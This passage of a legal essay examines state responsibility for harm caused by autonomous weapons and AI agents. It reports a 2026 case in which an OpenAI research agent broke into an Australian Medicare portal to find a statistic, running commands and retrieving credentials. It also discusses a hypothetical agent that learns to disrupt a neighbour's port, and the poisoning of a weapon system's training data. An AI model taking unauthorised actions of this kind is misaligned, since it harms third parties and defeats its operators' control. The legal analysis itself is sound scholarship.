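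Deeks doubts that the state could satisfy the abundance-of-caution standard, because thorough testing and a high confidence threshold should have prevented the error. This reasoning comes close to strict liability. The *Tallinn Manual* judges a decision to use force in self-defence by the information available at the time, and even a very well-tested system will sometimes fail. If each failure counts as evidence that the tests were inadequate, the standard becomes in effect an obligation of result. To remain a standard of care, it would have to allow a state with good test records to avoid a finding of breach even though two ships were sunk.

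The law of armed conflict adds little in this scenario because warships are lawful targets in wartime. The remaining issue under that law is whether the state, after its weapons review, could reasonably believe that the vehicles would attack only military targets in self-defence.

### Honest mistakes and Iran Air Flight 655

The case for excusing reasonable mistakes draws heavily on the downing of Iran Air Flight 655. On 3 July 1988 an American warship in the Persian Gulf shot down the civilian airliner, believing it was a hostile military aircraft, and killed all 290 people on board. The United States suggested that a mistake about whether an armed attack was under way might not make a state responsible. According to Deeks, who relies on the international lawyer Marko Milanovic, Britain, Italy, France, Argentina, Japan, Germany and Brazil seemed to agree.

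Milanovic cautiously concludes that an honest and objectively reasonable mistake might excuse an on-the-spot defensive reaction when the need for self-defence leaves "no choice of means, and no moment of deliberation". The phrase comes from Daniel Webster's letter about the *Caroline*, a ship that British forces destroyed in 1837.

Others reject the excuse. CCDCOE's *Mistake of fact (Law of State responsibility)* treats attribution and breach as objective, so a state's mistaken belief affects neither, and notes that the Articles on State Responsibility do not list mistake among the circumstances that excuse a breach. It also cites the 2003 Oil Platforms case, in which the International Court of Justice held that the necessity requirement for self-defence is "strict and objective". That case does not settle the matter, because it concerned American attacks on Iranian oil installations and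 the Court was rejecting a claim to discretion rather than a plea of honest error. CCDCOE's position goes too far if it means that belief can never matter to breach. Schmitt, following Milanovic, points out that human rights law and the law of armed conflict accept some honest and reasonable mistakes.

A case from 1904 shows how hard it is to draw a rule from such incidents. Russian warships fired on British trawlers, mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. A commission of inquiry found the firing unjustifiable. RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021) reads this finding as absolute liability because, by its account, the Russian commander had not been negligent. But the commission may equally have thought the mistake unreasonable, in which case a reasonableness test would lead to the same result.

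The destruction of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014 is more useful because the European Court of Human Rights ruled on it in July 2025 and held Russia responsible. FlightGlobal reports that the judges thought the missile had been fired "most likely in the mistaken belief that it had been a military aircraft". The mistake did not help Russia because, according to the court's *Q&A* (2025), nobody had taken measures to verify the target.

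The court also found a breach that did not depend on the moment of firing. In a later text, reproduced on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu, it recalled that Russia had taken no preventive measures against the risk that the missile system posed to civil aircraft. A state that deployed a learning system without such measures would commit the equivalent breach before the system selected anything. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” In War*, likewise emphasise that the law makes states, as well as individuals, responsible for preventing certain "mistakes". These obligations come from human rights law and the law of armed conflict, however, and other rules may not allow or punish mistakes on the same terms.

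A machine's mistake also fits Milanovic's exception awkwardly. An honest mistake is a sincerely held false belief. When the vehicles fired on the warships, no officer believed anything about those ships, and it is doubtful that software can be honest or dishonest. Deeks therefore has to assess the people who built, tested and deployed the system. But they had months or years to deliberate, while the commander Milanovic would excuse had perhaps a few minutes. A state relying on the exception would have to argue that the machine's reaction speed matters more than the time available to design it.

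Schmitt opposes a general excuse for reasonable mistakes because of who would bear the loss. A state owes reparation only for a wrongful act, so if a reasonable mistake is not wrongful, the state it harmed goes uncompensated. Schmitt would place the loss on the state that made the mistake, and thinks this is even more logical when that state had little control over the operation. The argument is strong for software, since the deploying state chose to give up that control and presumably benefited from doing so.

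Deeks mentions a possible compromise, under which the deploying state might have to pay for the damage even if its error was reasonable. The legal basis is Article 27(b) of the Articles on State Responsibility, on which the scholar Yaël Ronen relies. This is a weak basis for a duty to pay, because Article 27 provides only that invoking an excuse such as self-defence leaves open the question of compensation for material loss. The article also concerns excuses for conduct that would otherwise be wrongful, so it does not directly apply if a reasonable mistake means that the state met its obligation.

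States can still pay voluntarily. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims of Flight 655 without admitting legal liability. A government whose vehicles had sunk a ship might do the same, but the other state could not insist on it.

### Poisoned vehicles and force majeure

In another of Deeks's scenarios, a hostile state poisons the vehicles' training data so that they learn to see threats where there are none. The hostile state knows that the vehicles may fire at harmless objects but does not necessarily want them to. The vehicles mistake a cruise ship with 1,000 passengers for a warship about to attack. They launch missiles at the ship and at a naval operations centre in the country whose flag it flies, which is not involved in the dispute.

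Deeks describes the result of strict liability only for the sunken warships, but the same reasoning applies here. The deploying state used force against a country that had not attacked it. Its precautions would be irrelevant, and it would need a separate excuse.

Under objective reasonableness, responsibility depends largely on when the sabotage took place. If it came before the weapons review, the deploying state is probably responsible, since a reasonable state would have protected its data and run tests that revealed the damage. If the saboteur broke in after testing and altered the finished system, the deploying state has a better defence if its security was reasonable. Deeks would also consider whether the vehicles could disable themselves after a break-in. Under abundance of caution, the deploying state would probably be responsible even then, unless it had very strong security and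 could not reasonably have foreseen that another state had the skill to break in.

The deploying state might separately invoke force majeure. Under Article 23, a state's failure to meet an obligation is not wrongful if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control made compliance materially impossible. A typical case is a storm driving a military aircraft into foreign airspace. The excuse is unavailable if the situation is due to the state's own conduct, alone or together with other factors, or if the state assumed the risk, for example by accepting a danger in return for some advantage.

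Deeks sees two ways to apply this to the sabotaged vehicles. A state that took reasonable precautions might not have contributed to the error, so it could plead force majeure. Alternatively, the state should have foreseen such interference when it chose to use autonomous weapons, so the plea fails. The International Law Commission's commentary makes the second position harder to maintain in its simplest form. An assumption of risk must be unequivocal and directed towards those to whom the state owes the obligation, and a government that quietly launches a fleet of vehicles has made no such promise to its neighbours. A state that contributed unwittingly and in good faith may still be able to plead force majeure.

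The better objection is that the deploying state's own decisions made the accident possible, whereas a storm occurs regardless of what a state decides. The state kept loaded missiles at sea under software control and required no human confirmation before a launch. Force majeure might still be available if the saboteur had taken over the vehicles completely and fired the missiles itself, but it would then be doubtful whether the launch was the deploying state's act at all. If the saboteur only poisoned the data, the vehicles would still be operating on the state's behalf, and the launch would be much easier to attribute to the state.

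The deploying state might also claim that the saboteur coerced it. Under Article 18, a state that knowingly coerces another into a wrongful act is responsible for that act. But it is unclear whether a state can be coerced without noticing, and Deeks thinks the saboteur's conduct looks more like a hijacking.

Whether the saboteur broke the ban on force depends largely on what it could foresee. Few lawyers would describe corrupting data as a use of force in itself. If the saboteur could foresee that the vehicles might launch missiles, there is a stronger argument that it caused an unlawful use of force against the third country. It would also arguably have violated the law of armed conflict by enabling indiscriminate force that killed civilians. If it could not foresee the launches, Deeks would instead treat the sabotage as an unlawful intervention against the deploying state.

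The country that lost the cruise ship has to decide whether to use force in self-defence, which it has no need to do if it believes the deploying state's explanation. Deeks therefore expects the deploying state to make contact immediately and perhaps to share forensic records of the sabotage. The records would be useful evidence long before any court considered the case, though a navy may be reluctant to show a neighbour how its weapons choose targets.

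### Two fleets that provoke each other

Deeks's remaining scenario involves no malfunction or sabotage. A coastal state's vehicles detect a rival's vehicles just outside its territorial sea and approach them, using active sonar to gather information. The rival has trained its vehicles to jam such sonar. The coastal state's vehicles treat jamming as hostile and fire warning shots. The rival's vehicles, trained to defend themselves against anything that shoots in their direction, respond with missiles and sink the coastal state's vehicles. Each system behaved as its designers intended, but neither state had expected to meet another uncrewed fleet.

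Under strict liability, the rival would probably be responsible, though Deeks does not work this out. The United States holds that warning shots are not a use of force. If that is right, the rival's vehicles fired missiles when no armed attack had occurred, and the coastal state would not have broken the ban on force, even though its vehicles fired first.

Under a standard of objective reasonableness, by contrast, Deeks finds the individual steps hard to judge but thinks the better argument is that both states acted unreasonably by failing to foresee the escalation. Jamming is not particularly threatening, so the coastal state may have been unreasonable to make it a trigger for warning shots without requiring milder warnings first. The rival might reasonably have regarded shots in international waters as hostile, although no human life was at risk. An abundance of caution standard makes it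 easier to find both states at fault, because each would have had to test its vehicles against an opposing system and raise the threshold at which they responded.

Both states might plead force majeure. Deeks thinks this could have worked in 2015, when such encounters were rare, but not now that many states use underwater vehicles. Technical progress can therefore remove an excuse without any change in the written law. A state's duty also comes to depend on what other states have built, which they may keep secret. A state can reasonably prepare to meet another fleet, but it may have no way to know how that fleet will respond.

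### Which obligations require intent

Standards of care concern how hard a state tried, but some obligations also depend on what it intended. The plea that no human made the decision is most likely to succeed against those obligations. In October 2026 van Benthem, writing for EJIL: Talk!, asked whether the obligations that protect sovereignty include an element of intent. Following the *Tallinn Manual*, van Benthem distinguishes two ways a state can violate another's sovereignty. It can infringe the other's territorial integrity, or it can interfere with or take over the other's inherently governmental functions.

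Schmitt, like Haataja, holds that a state can violate sovereignty without intending to. Suppose a state sends an autonomous program to map a foreign network, which most lawyers would regard as lawful espionage, and the program unexpectedly damages the network. If the damage is serious enough, the state has violated sovereignty, even if nobody intended or could have foreseen the damage. Schmitt thinks a mistake of fact would not excuse the violation either, although the law on this point is unsettled.

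The ban on intervention, by contrast, protects matters that each state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy, and a state breaches it only by using coercion. In 2019 the Dutch government described coercion as compelling a state to do something it would not otherwise do voluntarily, and added that the goal must be to change the target's behaviour. Schmitt infers that intervention requires intent.

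In Schmitt's example, a state uses autonomous software to steal vaccine research during a pandemic. The laboratories discover the theft and shut down to check their data, which delays the vaccine. The delay affects the victim state's response to the pandemic, which that state is free to decide for itself. But the state that stole the research wanted only the research, so on Schmitt's account the delay is not an unlawful intervention.

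A state could benefit from this requirement through a learning system's behaviour, without anyone planning it. Suppose an agent tasked with reducing attacks from abroad learns that attacks fall when a neighbour tightens its internet regulations, and that the neighbour does so after disruptions to its largest port. The agent then begins to disrupt the port. To the neighbour this looks like coercion, but no official sought to change the neighbour's policy, and it is doubtful that the law would treat the agent's learned strategy as the state's intent. The lack of a human decision could therefore defeat a claim that would otherwise succeed. The neighbour could still complain of a violation of sovereignty, and the state's defence would weaken once officials understood the pattern and let it continue.

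The use of force is the hardest of the three to classify. Nuno Marques, a doctoral researcher in law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, argued in 2026 that the law assesses it mainly by its effects. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice assessed an armed attack by its "scale and effects". Australia, Estonia, France and the United States judge cyber operations by consequences such as death, destruction or severe disruption of critical infrastructure. They seldom require proof that anyone specifically intended those consequences.

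This shows how grave an operation must be to count as force, but does not fully establish that a state which causes such effects by accident has broken the Charter. A court could use effects to decide whether something was an armed attack and still accept a reasonable mistake as a defence, the position Milanovic cautiously favours.

### Marques on foreseeability

Marques would make states responsible for the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deploying AI in cyber operations. When software is opaque, a particular step may have no human intention behind it, and nobody may be able to reconstruct why the system took it. A court can still ask what a reasonable state would have expected. Marques therefore combines two tests of causation, requiring that the harm would not have occurred without the state's conduct and that the connection was direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility.

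The proposal deals well with bad preparation. A state that deploys a program without adequate testing or supervision could not escape responsibility by showing that no officer wanted the result. Marques counts Stuxnet's spread beyond its target as foreseeable, because such programs are inherently liable to spread. Many attacks on the software itself are also foreseeable. Data poisoning is a well-documented technique, so a state that failed to guard against it could not call the resulting harm unforeseeable. Only highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might break the causal chain between the deployment and the harm. Deeks makes a similar exception for a saboteur with unexpected skill.

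But requiring foreseeability narrows responsibility where the existing rule requires neither intent nor care. On Schmitt's account, a state violates sovereignty even if nobody could have foreseen the damage. If foreseeability is part of causation, as Marques suggests, it would apply to that rule too, and a careful state whose system acted unforeseeably would gain a defence that it does not have today. This would reopen the gap the proposal was meant to close. Foreseeability would also not replace the intent to coerce required by the rule against intervention, unless states agreed to change that rule.

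The size of the gap would depend on how precisely someone had to foresee the event. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI had ample warning that its agents would look for another way out, but apparently none that they would choose that target. If a claimant must show that the particular step was foreseeable, this will often be impossible with learning systems, because people use them partly to find steps that their makers did not think of. A claimant who only has to show that some harm of the same general kind was foreseeable will usually succeed on that point, since a state that gives an agent passwords and a network connection can expect that the agent might use them on someone else's computer.

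The broader test is more persuasive, because a state decides whether to deploy a system based on general risks. But even under this test, if a new kind of system causes a kind of harm that nobody has seen before, the first victim might have no claim, although later victims of the same behaviour would.

Foreseeability also raises the problem of proof again, because the deploying state holds the test results and incident reports that show what it should have expected. Deeks's approach, which makes the deploying state prove that it was careful, would work better here than Marques's test alone. It would also discourage governments from testing less to avoid learning about risks, since missing records would count against them.

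### The service shutdown in State B

CCDCOE's *Scenario 23*, which includes an attack on a hospital's computers, examines sovereignty, intervention, the use of force and human rights. State B could raise the first three in its case against State A, whose defensive agent activated dormant code and cut off the messaging service that hospitals used.

B's best claim is that A violated its sovereignty, and A's lack of intent does not defeat that claim. A's real defence is that the outage was too slight to be a violation. According to Schmitt, an operation that causes more than trivial physical damage or injury on another state's territory clearly violates sovereignty. Under the prevailing view, so does one that causes a permanent loss of functionality, and an operation that makes physical repair or replacement necessary also qualifies. The service in B returned at 08:00, when A's officers stopped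 the code. B has a good claim if the operator had to replace equipment afterwards, but many states might consider the outage too minor if it only had to restart some machines.

Different national positions would lead to opposite results on the same facts. France says its sovereignty is breached by any effect that another state produces on French territory by digital means, so B would win easily on the French view. In 2018 the British attorney general denied that international law contains a separate rule of sovereignty for such operations. On that view, B would have to prove intervention or a use of force.

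B should also find out whether any patient suffered serious injury because an ambulance arrived late. If so, B could point to physical harm on its territory and would no longer depend on the threshold for lost functionality. It would still have to link the injury to the outage, and a hospital with a working telephone line might have been able to send the ambulance anyway.

B might claim interference with government functions because this requires no damage. But Schmitt limits these functions to those that only a state can perform or authorise, such as collecting taxes, running elections and enforcing the law. Hospitals and messaging services may not qualify, since private companies run them in many countries. B would have a stronger case if its government had been using the service to manage a national emergency that night.

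A claim of unlawful intervention would probably fail. The agent acted to stop hostile traffic, and nobody in A wanted to influence how B ran its hospitals. The claim would probably still fail for the period after 02:40, when A's officers knew about the outage and let it continue, because they did not use it to force a decision on B. If they had told B that the service would return only after B changed its telecom regulations, that would have been an attempt at coercion.

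If nobody died, six hours without a messaging service is unlikely to resemble a military attack closely enough to count as a use of force. Several deaths would change the assessment, although A could argue that they resulted only indirectly from the shutdown. The *Tallinn Manual* treats directness as an important factor, and Marques's test of foreseeability would also be relevant. A's intelligence service had hidden code in a telecom operator's equipment, and hospitals' reliance on telecom services is easy to foresee.

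Even if B establishes a breach, A may try to justify it. Force majeure would be a weak justification, since A's own services had planted the code and left its record where the agent could read it. Compliance was also not impossible from 02:40, because the officers could have stopped the code.

A would do better to call the shutdown a countermeasure, but that defence works only if the hostile traffic was a wrongful act for which B was responsible. The fact that the traffic passed through a company in B does not prove this. B might be at fault if it knew of the traffic and failed to take reasonable steps against it. A would bear the usual risk of blaming the wrong state. Most of the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts would excuse a reasonable error only in self-defence, because failing to respond to an armed attack can have extremely serious consequences. A minority would also excuse an honest and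 reasonable mistake in taking countermeasures.

A countermeasure must also be proportionate to the injury, and a state should normally give notice before taking one. Several governments accept that notice may be unnecessary when it would defeat the countermeasure's purpose, and this exception could cover the first minutes of an automatic response. State A would find it harder to show proportionality if the traffic had only slowed its office networks.

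A can plead necessity even if B has done nothing wrong. A would have to show that the shutdown was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and that it did not seriously impair an essential interest of B. The loss of a service that hospitals use to direct ambulances makes the last condition hard to meet. So does the choice to leave the code running until morning, unless A can show that its officers had no other way to keep the traffic out after they learned of the outage.

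## The breached Australian Medicare portal and agents run by private companies

State A's cyber command ran its own agent, so B could trace the shutdown to a state organ. But many of the most capable agents belong to companies. In June 2026, an agent run by OpenAI broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI is an American company, but that alone does not make the break-in an act of the United States.

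### The search for a spending figure

OpenAI trains and tests its models on research questions to make them better at finding and interpreting public information. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. OpenAI said the model had trouble finding the figure and "took actions that we had not authorised it to take" (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*). The experimental model was for internal use and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products.

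Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June in Australia (still 18 June in the United States), it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Services Australia, the agency that administers the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, publishes statistics through this portal.

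The agent found it could make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. According to OpenAI's statement, the agent ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. It also looked through the portal's source code, still searching for the spending figure. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records. In its review, the company also found that agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system.

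The evidence that nobody ordered the break-in comes mainly from OpenAI, which has an interest in saying so. It is still convincing, because a company would have little reason to attack a foreign government for a figure about skin medicines. The case also differs from the intrusion at Hugging Face, where OpenAI had asked its agents to hack a test program. Here OpenAI had asked for a statistic, and the agent went from reading public pages to breaking into a server.

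### How Australia found out and responded

OpenAI did not notice the break-in when it happened. It began reviewing earlier training and test runs after the Hugging Face intrusion in July, and its security team had documented the Medicare case by 12 August. The company then waited another four weeks before telling the agencies. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and give them a detailed account. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

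On 10 September, 84 days after the break-in, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the message the next afternoon during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and reported it that day to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

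Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time. In the transcript *Press conference* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026), he called the delay and the use of a public mailbox unacceptable. The government set up a taskforce and asked for urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the federal police. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, as calling the impact "relatively minor" because the agent had reached only aggregated statistics. Marles also said the system had not been compromised in any way, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of commands and files on the server.

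OpenAI's account also changed. Its email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. Australia had begun a forensic investigation by then, but it had relied on the operator to learn of the incident in the first place.

In its statement *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its own response. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to a parliamentary committee on 6 October, saying the models had used the websites "in ways they were not directed to", as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not publish the findings. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to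 Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the recommendations include considering compulsory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents and examining options for a "failure to prevent" offence.

These measures concern the company and Australia's own agencies, not the United States. A journalist at the press conference asked whether the AI had started this by itself or a state actor was behind it, though Albanese had already explained that it began with OpenAI's research team. Neither Albanese's opening statement nor Marles's reported remarks accused the American government of anything. In EJIL: Talk! on 2 October, Van Benthem included the breach among incidents that had so far involved only companies, or companies and governments.

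To make the breach a dispute between states, Australia would have to show that OpenAI's conduct was attributable to the United States. Under the Articles on State Responsibility, it could do this by showing that the United States delegated governmental authority to OpenAI, instructed or controlled its conduct, or later adopted that conduct as its own.

### Delegated governmental authority

Article 5 covers people and bodies that are not state organs but that the state's law has empowered to exercise governmental authority. Their conduct is an act of the state if they are using that authority at the time. The International Law Commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers, where an arrest by the company's guards is an act of the state but the sale of a ticket is not.

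Article 5 does not define governmental authority, but the Commission's commentary lists the relevant factors: the content of the powers, how the state confers them, their purpose, and how far the body must account to the government for using them. Controlling immigration at an airport would usually qualify, but looking up medicine spending would not, since any university or journalist may do so without public powers.

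A licence to train AI models would not change this. A state that licenses or regulates an activity permits it, but Article 5 requires the state to have given the company some of its own authority. Even then, Article 5 would cover only what the company did in exercising that authority. If American law authorised OpenAI to defend federal networks, its work on those networks could count as conduct of the United States, but a training exercise about skin medicines would not.

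### Instructions, direction or control

Under Article 8, a state's instructions, direction or control can each make private conduct an act of that state, but they must relate to the conduct that the injured state complains about. A general relationship with the government is not enough.

The International Court of Justice set the standard for control in its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States. Nicaragua wanted the United States held responsible for abuses committed by the contras, an armed group fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held that the United States would be responsible only if it had effective control of the operations during which the contras committed the abuses, and that providing money, equipment and planning was not enough.

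The Court did hold the United States responsible for its own conduct, because arming and training the contras breached the ban on intervention. A victim of a company's agent could make the same argument. If a government knowingly supplied a company with computers and stolen passwords for attacks abroad, the supply might be wrongful even if the attacks were not attributable to the government.

In the Bosnian Genocide case of 2007, the Court confirmed the test and stated its requirements more explicitly. Bosnian Serb forces had killed thousands of men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995, and Bosnia argued that the killings were acts of Serbia. The Court first asked whether the forces depended so completely on Serbia that they amounted to one of its organs, and found that they did not. It then looked for Serbian instructions or effective control over each operation in which the violations occurred.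 It found neither, and Serbia's general support for the Bosnian Serb army was not enough to make the killings its acts.

Bosnia had relied on a looser test from the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, under which a state is responsible for the acts of an organised armed group if it has "overall control" of the group. The Court rejected this test for state responsibility because it would make states answer for conduct too remote from their own. The test might not have helped Australia anyway, since the tribunal had designed it for organised groups with a military structure, which a commercial laboratory lacks.

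The effective control test is not met on the known facts, because there is no sign that the American government had any part in the research task. If the government had paid for the research and an official had picked the question about medicines, the official would have chosen what the agent looked for but not how it searched, and would have had no more warning of the break-in than OpenAI did.

Under the test, a state that controls an operation can be responsible for abuses committed during it, even if it did not order them. Australia could therefore argue that the relevant operation was the whole research task and that the official controlled it. The United States would reply that the relevant operation was the break-in, which nobody controlled. A similar dispute about how to describe the conduct arose in State A's case, but there the agent's users belonged to a state organ, so B did not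 have to prove control over them.

Control would also be hard to prove. Claimants usually try to show it through plans, orders and progress reports. A company that did not order an act has no such documents about it, so no government official could have received them. OpenAI took about eight weeks to discover what its agent had done, and a government that controlled the agent only through OpenAI would have had even less influence over it than the company did. If officials could watch the agent at work and stop it themselves, their control would not depend on what the company knew.

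### The same agent under a defence contract

Suppose a foreign defence ministry hires a company to study medicine supplies in Australia, and the company gives the work to the same agent. The contract limits the study to published figures. When the agent fails to find one of these figures, it breaks into the Medicare portal.

According to the International Law Commission's commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions to private persons does not generally take on the risk that they will carry out those instructions unlawfully. But if the state has effective control of what they do, their acts can be attributed to it even if they disregard a particular instruction. As in State A's case, the test is whether the unauthorised act was incidental to the mission or clearly beyond it.

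The ministry's opponents would say that the break-in was incidental because it served the study. OpenAI's account of the real case supports them on the facts, since it describes the agent as looking for the same information throughout. But a human researcher who broke into an archive at night to finish a report for the ministry would also be looking for the same information throughout, and few people would call that burglary part of the ministry's mission.

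Purpose is an especially poor test for a learning system, because the system's unauthorised steps nearly always serve the goal that someone gave it. An agent might take over a hospital's computers to speed up its calculations, or guess an official's password to open a spreadsheet. If every such step counted as incidental, the words "clearly beyond" would exclude almost nothing. A better test is to compare the unauthorised step with the kind of work the state hired the company to do. Breaking into servers is a different kind of work from reading published statistics, so the break-in probably remains the company's own act.

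The answer changes if the ministry hired the company to break into computers. The *Tallinn Manual* considers an operation by a private group under a state's effective control in which malware unexpectedly spreads to a third state. The state is responsible for the spread, even though it intended a different target, because the spread is incidental to the operation. By the same reasoning, if a ministry hired a company to break into another country's health systems and the company's agent entered Australia's instead, the ministry's state would be responsible.

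Attribution is easier still in the manual's example of the company that hacks back, because defending government networks is an exercise of governmental authority, so Articles 5 and 7 both apply. It would be harder if the company had no delegated authority and merely worked under the ministry's control, because the injured state would then have to show that hacking back was incidental to the defence. It probably could, since a counterattack on an intruder is close to the work the company was doing.

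In another variation of the medicine study, the ministry's officers control the search. They choose which websites the agent visits, follow its log and can pause it. The contract still includes the instruction to use published figures, but the officers are watching when the agent starts sending commands to the server. The ministry could hardly rely on that instruction if its officers let the agent continue.

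| Facts | Basis for attribution | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI runs the agent for its own training | None | OpenAI's act only |
| A ministry buys a study of published figures and leaves the company to carry it out | Instructions (Article 8) | Probably not the state's act |
| The ministry's officers supervise the search and can stop it | Control (Article 8) | Probably the state's act |
| The ministry hires the company to enter foreign systems, and the agent enters another country's as well | Instructions or control (Article 8) | Probably the state's act |
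| The law entrusts the company with defending government networks, and the agent hacks back | Delegated authority (Articles 5 and 7) | The state's act |

One drawback of comparing the kind of work is that a ministry that wanted stolen data could commission harmless-sounding research from a company whose agents were known to break in. A single break-in might surprise everyone, but if the ministry received files that were plainly not public and then ordered more of the same, it would know how the company obtained its results. A tribunal could then infer that the later contracts were instructions to break in, whatever their wording.

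Even if the break-in were a state's act, Australia's claim of breach would be weak. Copying statistics from a government server resembles espionage, which most lawyers do not consider a violation of sovereignty in itself. OpenAI reported in its September email that its model had deleted no data and kept no access. The test file that the model created on the server might be enough for a state that accepts the French view of sovereignty, but many other states would consider it trivial.

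### Adopting a company's act afterwards

The leading example of adoption under Article 11 is the occupation of the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979. The International Court of Justice did not find that the militants were acting for Iran when they seized the building. Ayatollah Khomeini then endorsed the occupation and declared that the hostages would stay until the United States handed over the former Shah. The Court held that this policy turned the continuing occupation and detention into acts of Iran.

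Khomeini's decree went beyond praising the militants by making the detention an instrument of government policy. By contrast, an American agency that quietly read the files stolen from the Medicare portal would not have adopted the break-in.

Suppose instead that an intelligence service learned of the break-in and told the company to keep the access open. The company would then be acting on instructions, so the later access would be an act of the state under Article 8. The original break-in would remain the company's act unless the state also claimed it as its own. A home state can therefore avoid Article 11 by saying nothing, in which case the article is of little use to a victim.

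### Due diligence as a fallback

If the break-in was not an act of the United States, Australia could still complain that the United States failed to prevent it. That claim would rest on the United States' own omission, so Australia would not need to attribute OpenAI's conduct to any state. The Corfu Channel case of 1949 is the source most often cited for a duty to prevent such acts.

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never determined who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because every state has an obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts contrary to other states' rights.

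Britain had no direct proof of what Albania knew. The Court refused to presume knowledge merely because the mines were in Albanian waters, and it left the burden of proof with Britain. But since a state's exclusive control of its territory makes direct proof difficult for outsiders, the Court allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and experts found that lookouts on the coast would have seen the minelaying. The Court concluded that the mines could not have been laid without Albania's knowledge.

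Unlike activity at sea, which a coastguard can observe, a few commands sent from a data centre in June would have looked like ordinary traffic to any American official. Even OpenAI did not identify them until August, and there is no evidence that the government knew earlier. The *Tallinn Manual* also accepts constructive knowledge, meaning that the state should have known in the circumstances, but most of its experts rejected a general duty to monitor networks. On that view, the United States was not at fault for failing to notice the break-in.

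The argument is stronger for any incident after the Hugging Face intrusion, because from July 2026 governments knew that agents under test could leave their assigned task and attack outsiders. But they knew only of a risk, whereas Albania knew of a particular minefield. A state could answer that it did not know which company's agent would attack next, or whom it would attack.

Some obligations do arise from knowledge of a risk. In the Bosnian Genocide case, the Court held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent a massacre that was not its own act. Serbia had influence over the Bosnian Serb forces and should have recognised the serious danger, so it had to use the means reasonably available to it. But that duty came from the Genocide Convention, and the Court said it was not setting a general rule for every obligation to prevent harm.

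The remedy can also be smaller when a state is responsible only for an omission. Bosnia received no financial compensation because the Court could not conclude that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had done its duty. Australia would face the same difficulty, since it would have to show what the American government could have done before 18 June and that doing so would have kept an experimental model away from the portal.

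States also disagree about whether a general duty of due diligence binds them in cyberspace. A United Nations group of government experts agreed in 2015 that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful cyber acts, but called this a voluntary norm. The Netherlands, Germany and France treat due diligence as a legal obligation. Britain, Israel and New Zealand have doubted that customary law yet contains such a rule for cyber operations. The United States wrote in a 2021 submission to the United Nations that it had not identified the state practice needed to support a general obligation.

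The American position would be a serious problem for Australia, whose own position is cautious. Australia holds that a state should take reasonable steps if it is aware of an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory and is able to stop it. OpenAI's break-in was not strictly such an act, because a private company does not owe Australia the obligations that a state does. Supporters of the duty usually answer that it also covers private operations that would be wrongful if the home state had carried them out. But they also tend to require serious adverse consequences, and Marles described the impact as relatively minor, which would weaken Australia's case.

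If a government's duty begins only when it knows what companies' agents are doing, it has some reason not to ask. Requiring companies to report to their home state would reduce that problem. If OpenAI had been required to tell the American government in August what its security team had found, American officials could have warned Australia about the open flaw four weeks before the email arrived. If they had said nothing, Australia would have had evidence of what they knew and when, though it would still have needed to persuade the United States that the duty exists.

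## Accidental missile launches and a fallen satellite

Australia's complaint was against a company, and no government is yet known to have brought a claim against another over something a learning system did without being asked. But states have had to account to each other for machines that do not learn, whose behavior people had fixed in advance. A Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, a Ukrainian missile hit an airliner in 2001, and an Indian missile landed in Pakistan in 2022. In each case a government had to explain harm that none of its officials had wanted. It could deny that the act was its own, deny that it had broken a rule, or pay without admitting either.

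### Siberia Airlines Flight 1812

On 4 October 2001 a Siberia Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 flying from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk broke up over the Black Sea, killing all 78 people on board. Ukrainian forces were holding an air-defence exercise in Crimea at the time. Flight International reports that they fired an S-200 missile at a target drone, but the missile missed and locked on to the airliner. American officials believed that another missile had already destroyed the drone and that the S-200 then locked on to the airliner, about 250 kilometres further away.

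According to both accounts, soldiers chose the drone as the target and the missile's guidance led it to something else. This is as close as older weapons come to a widening of scope, although the S-200 was only following fixed rules for homing on a radar reflection.

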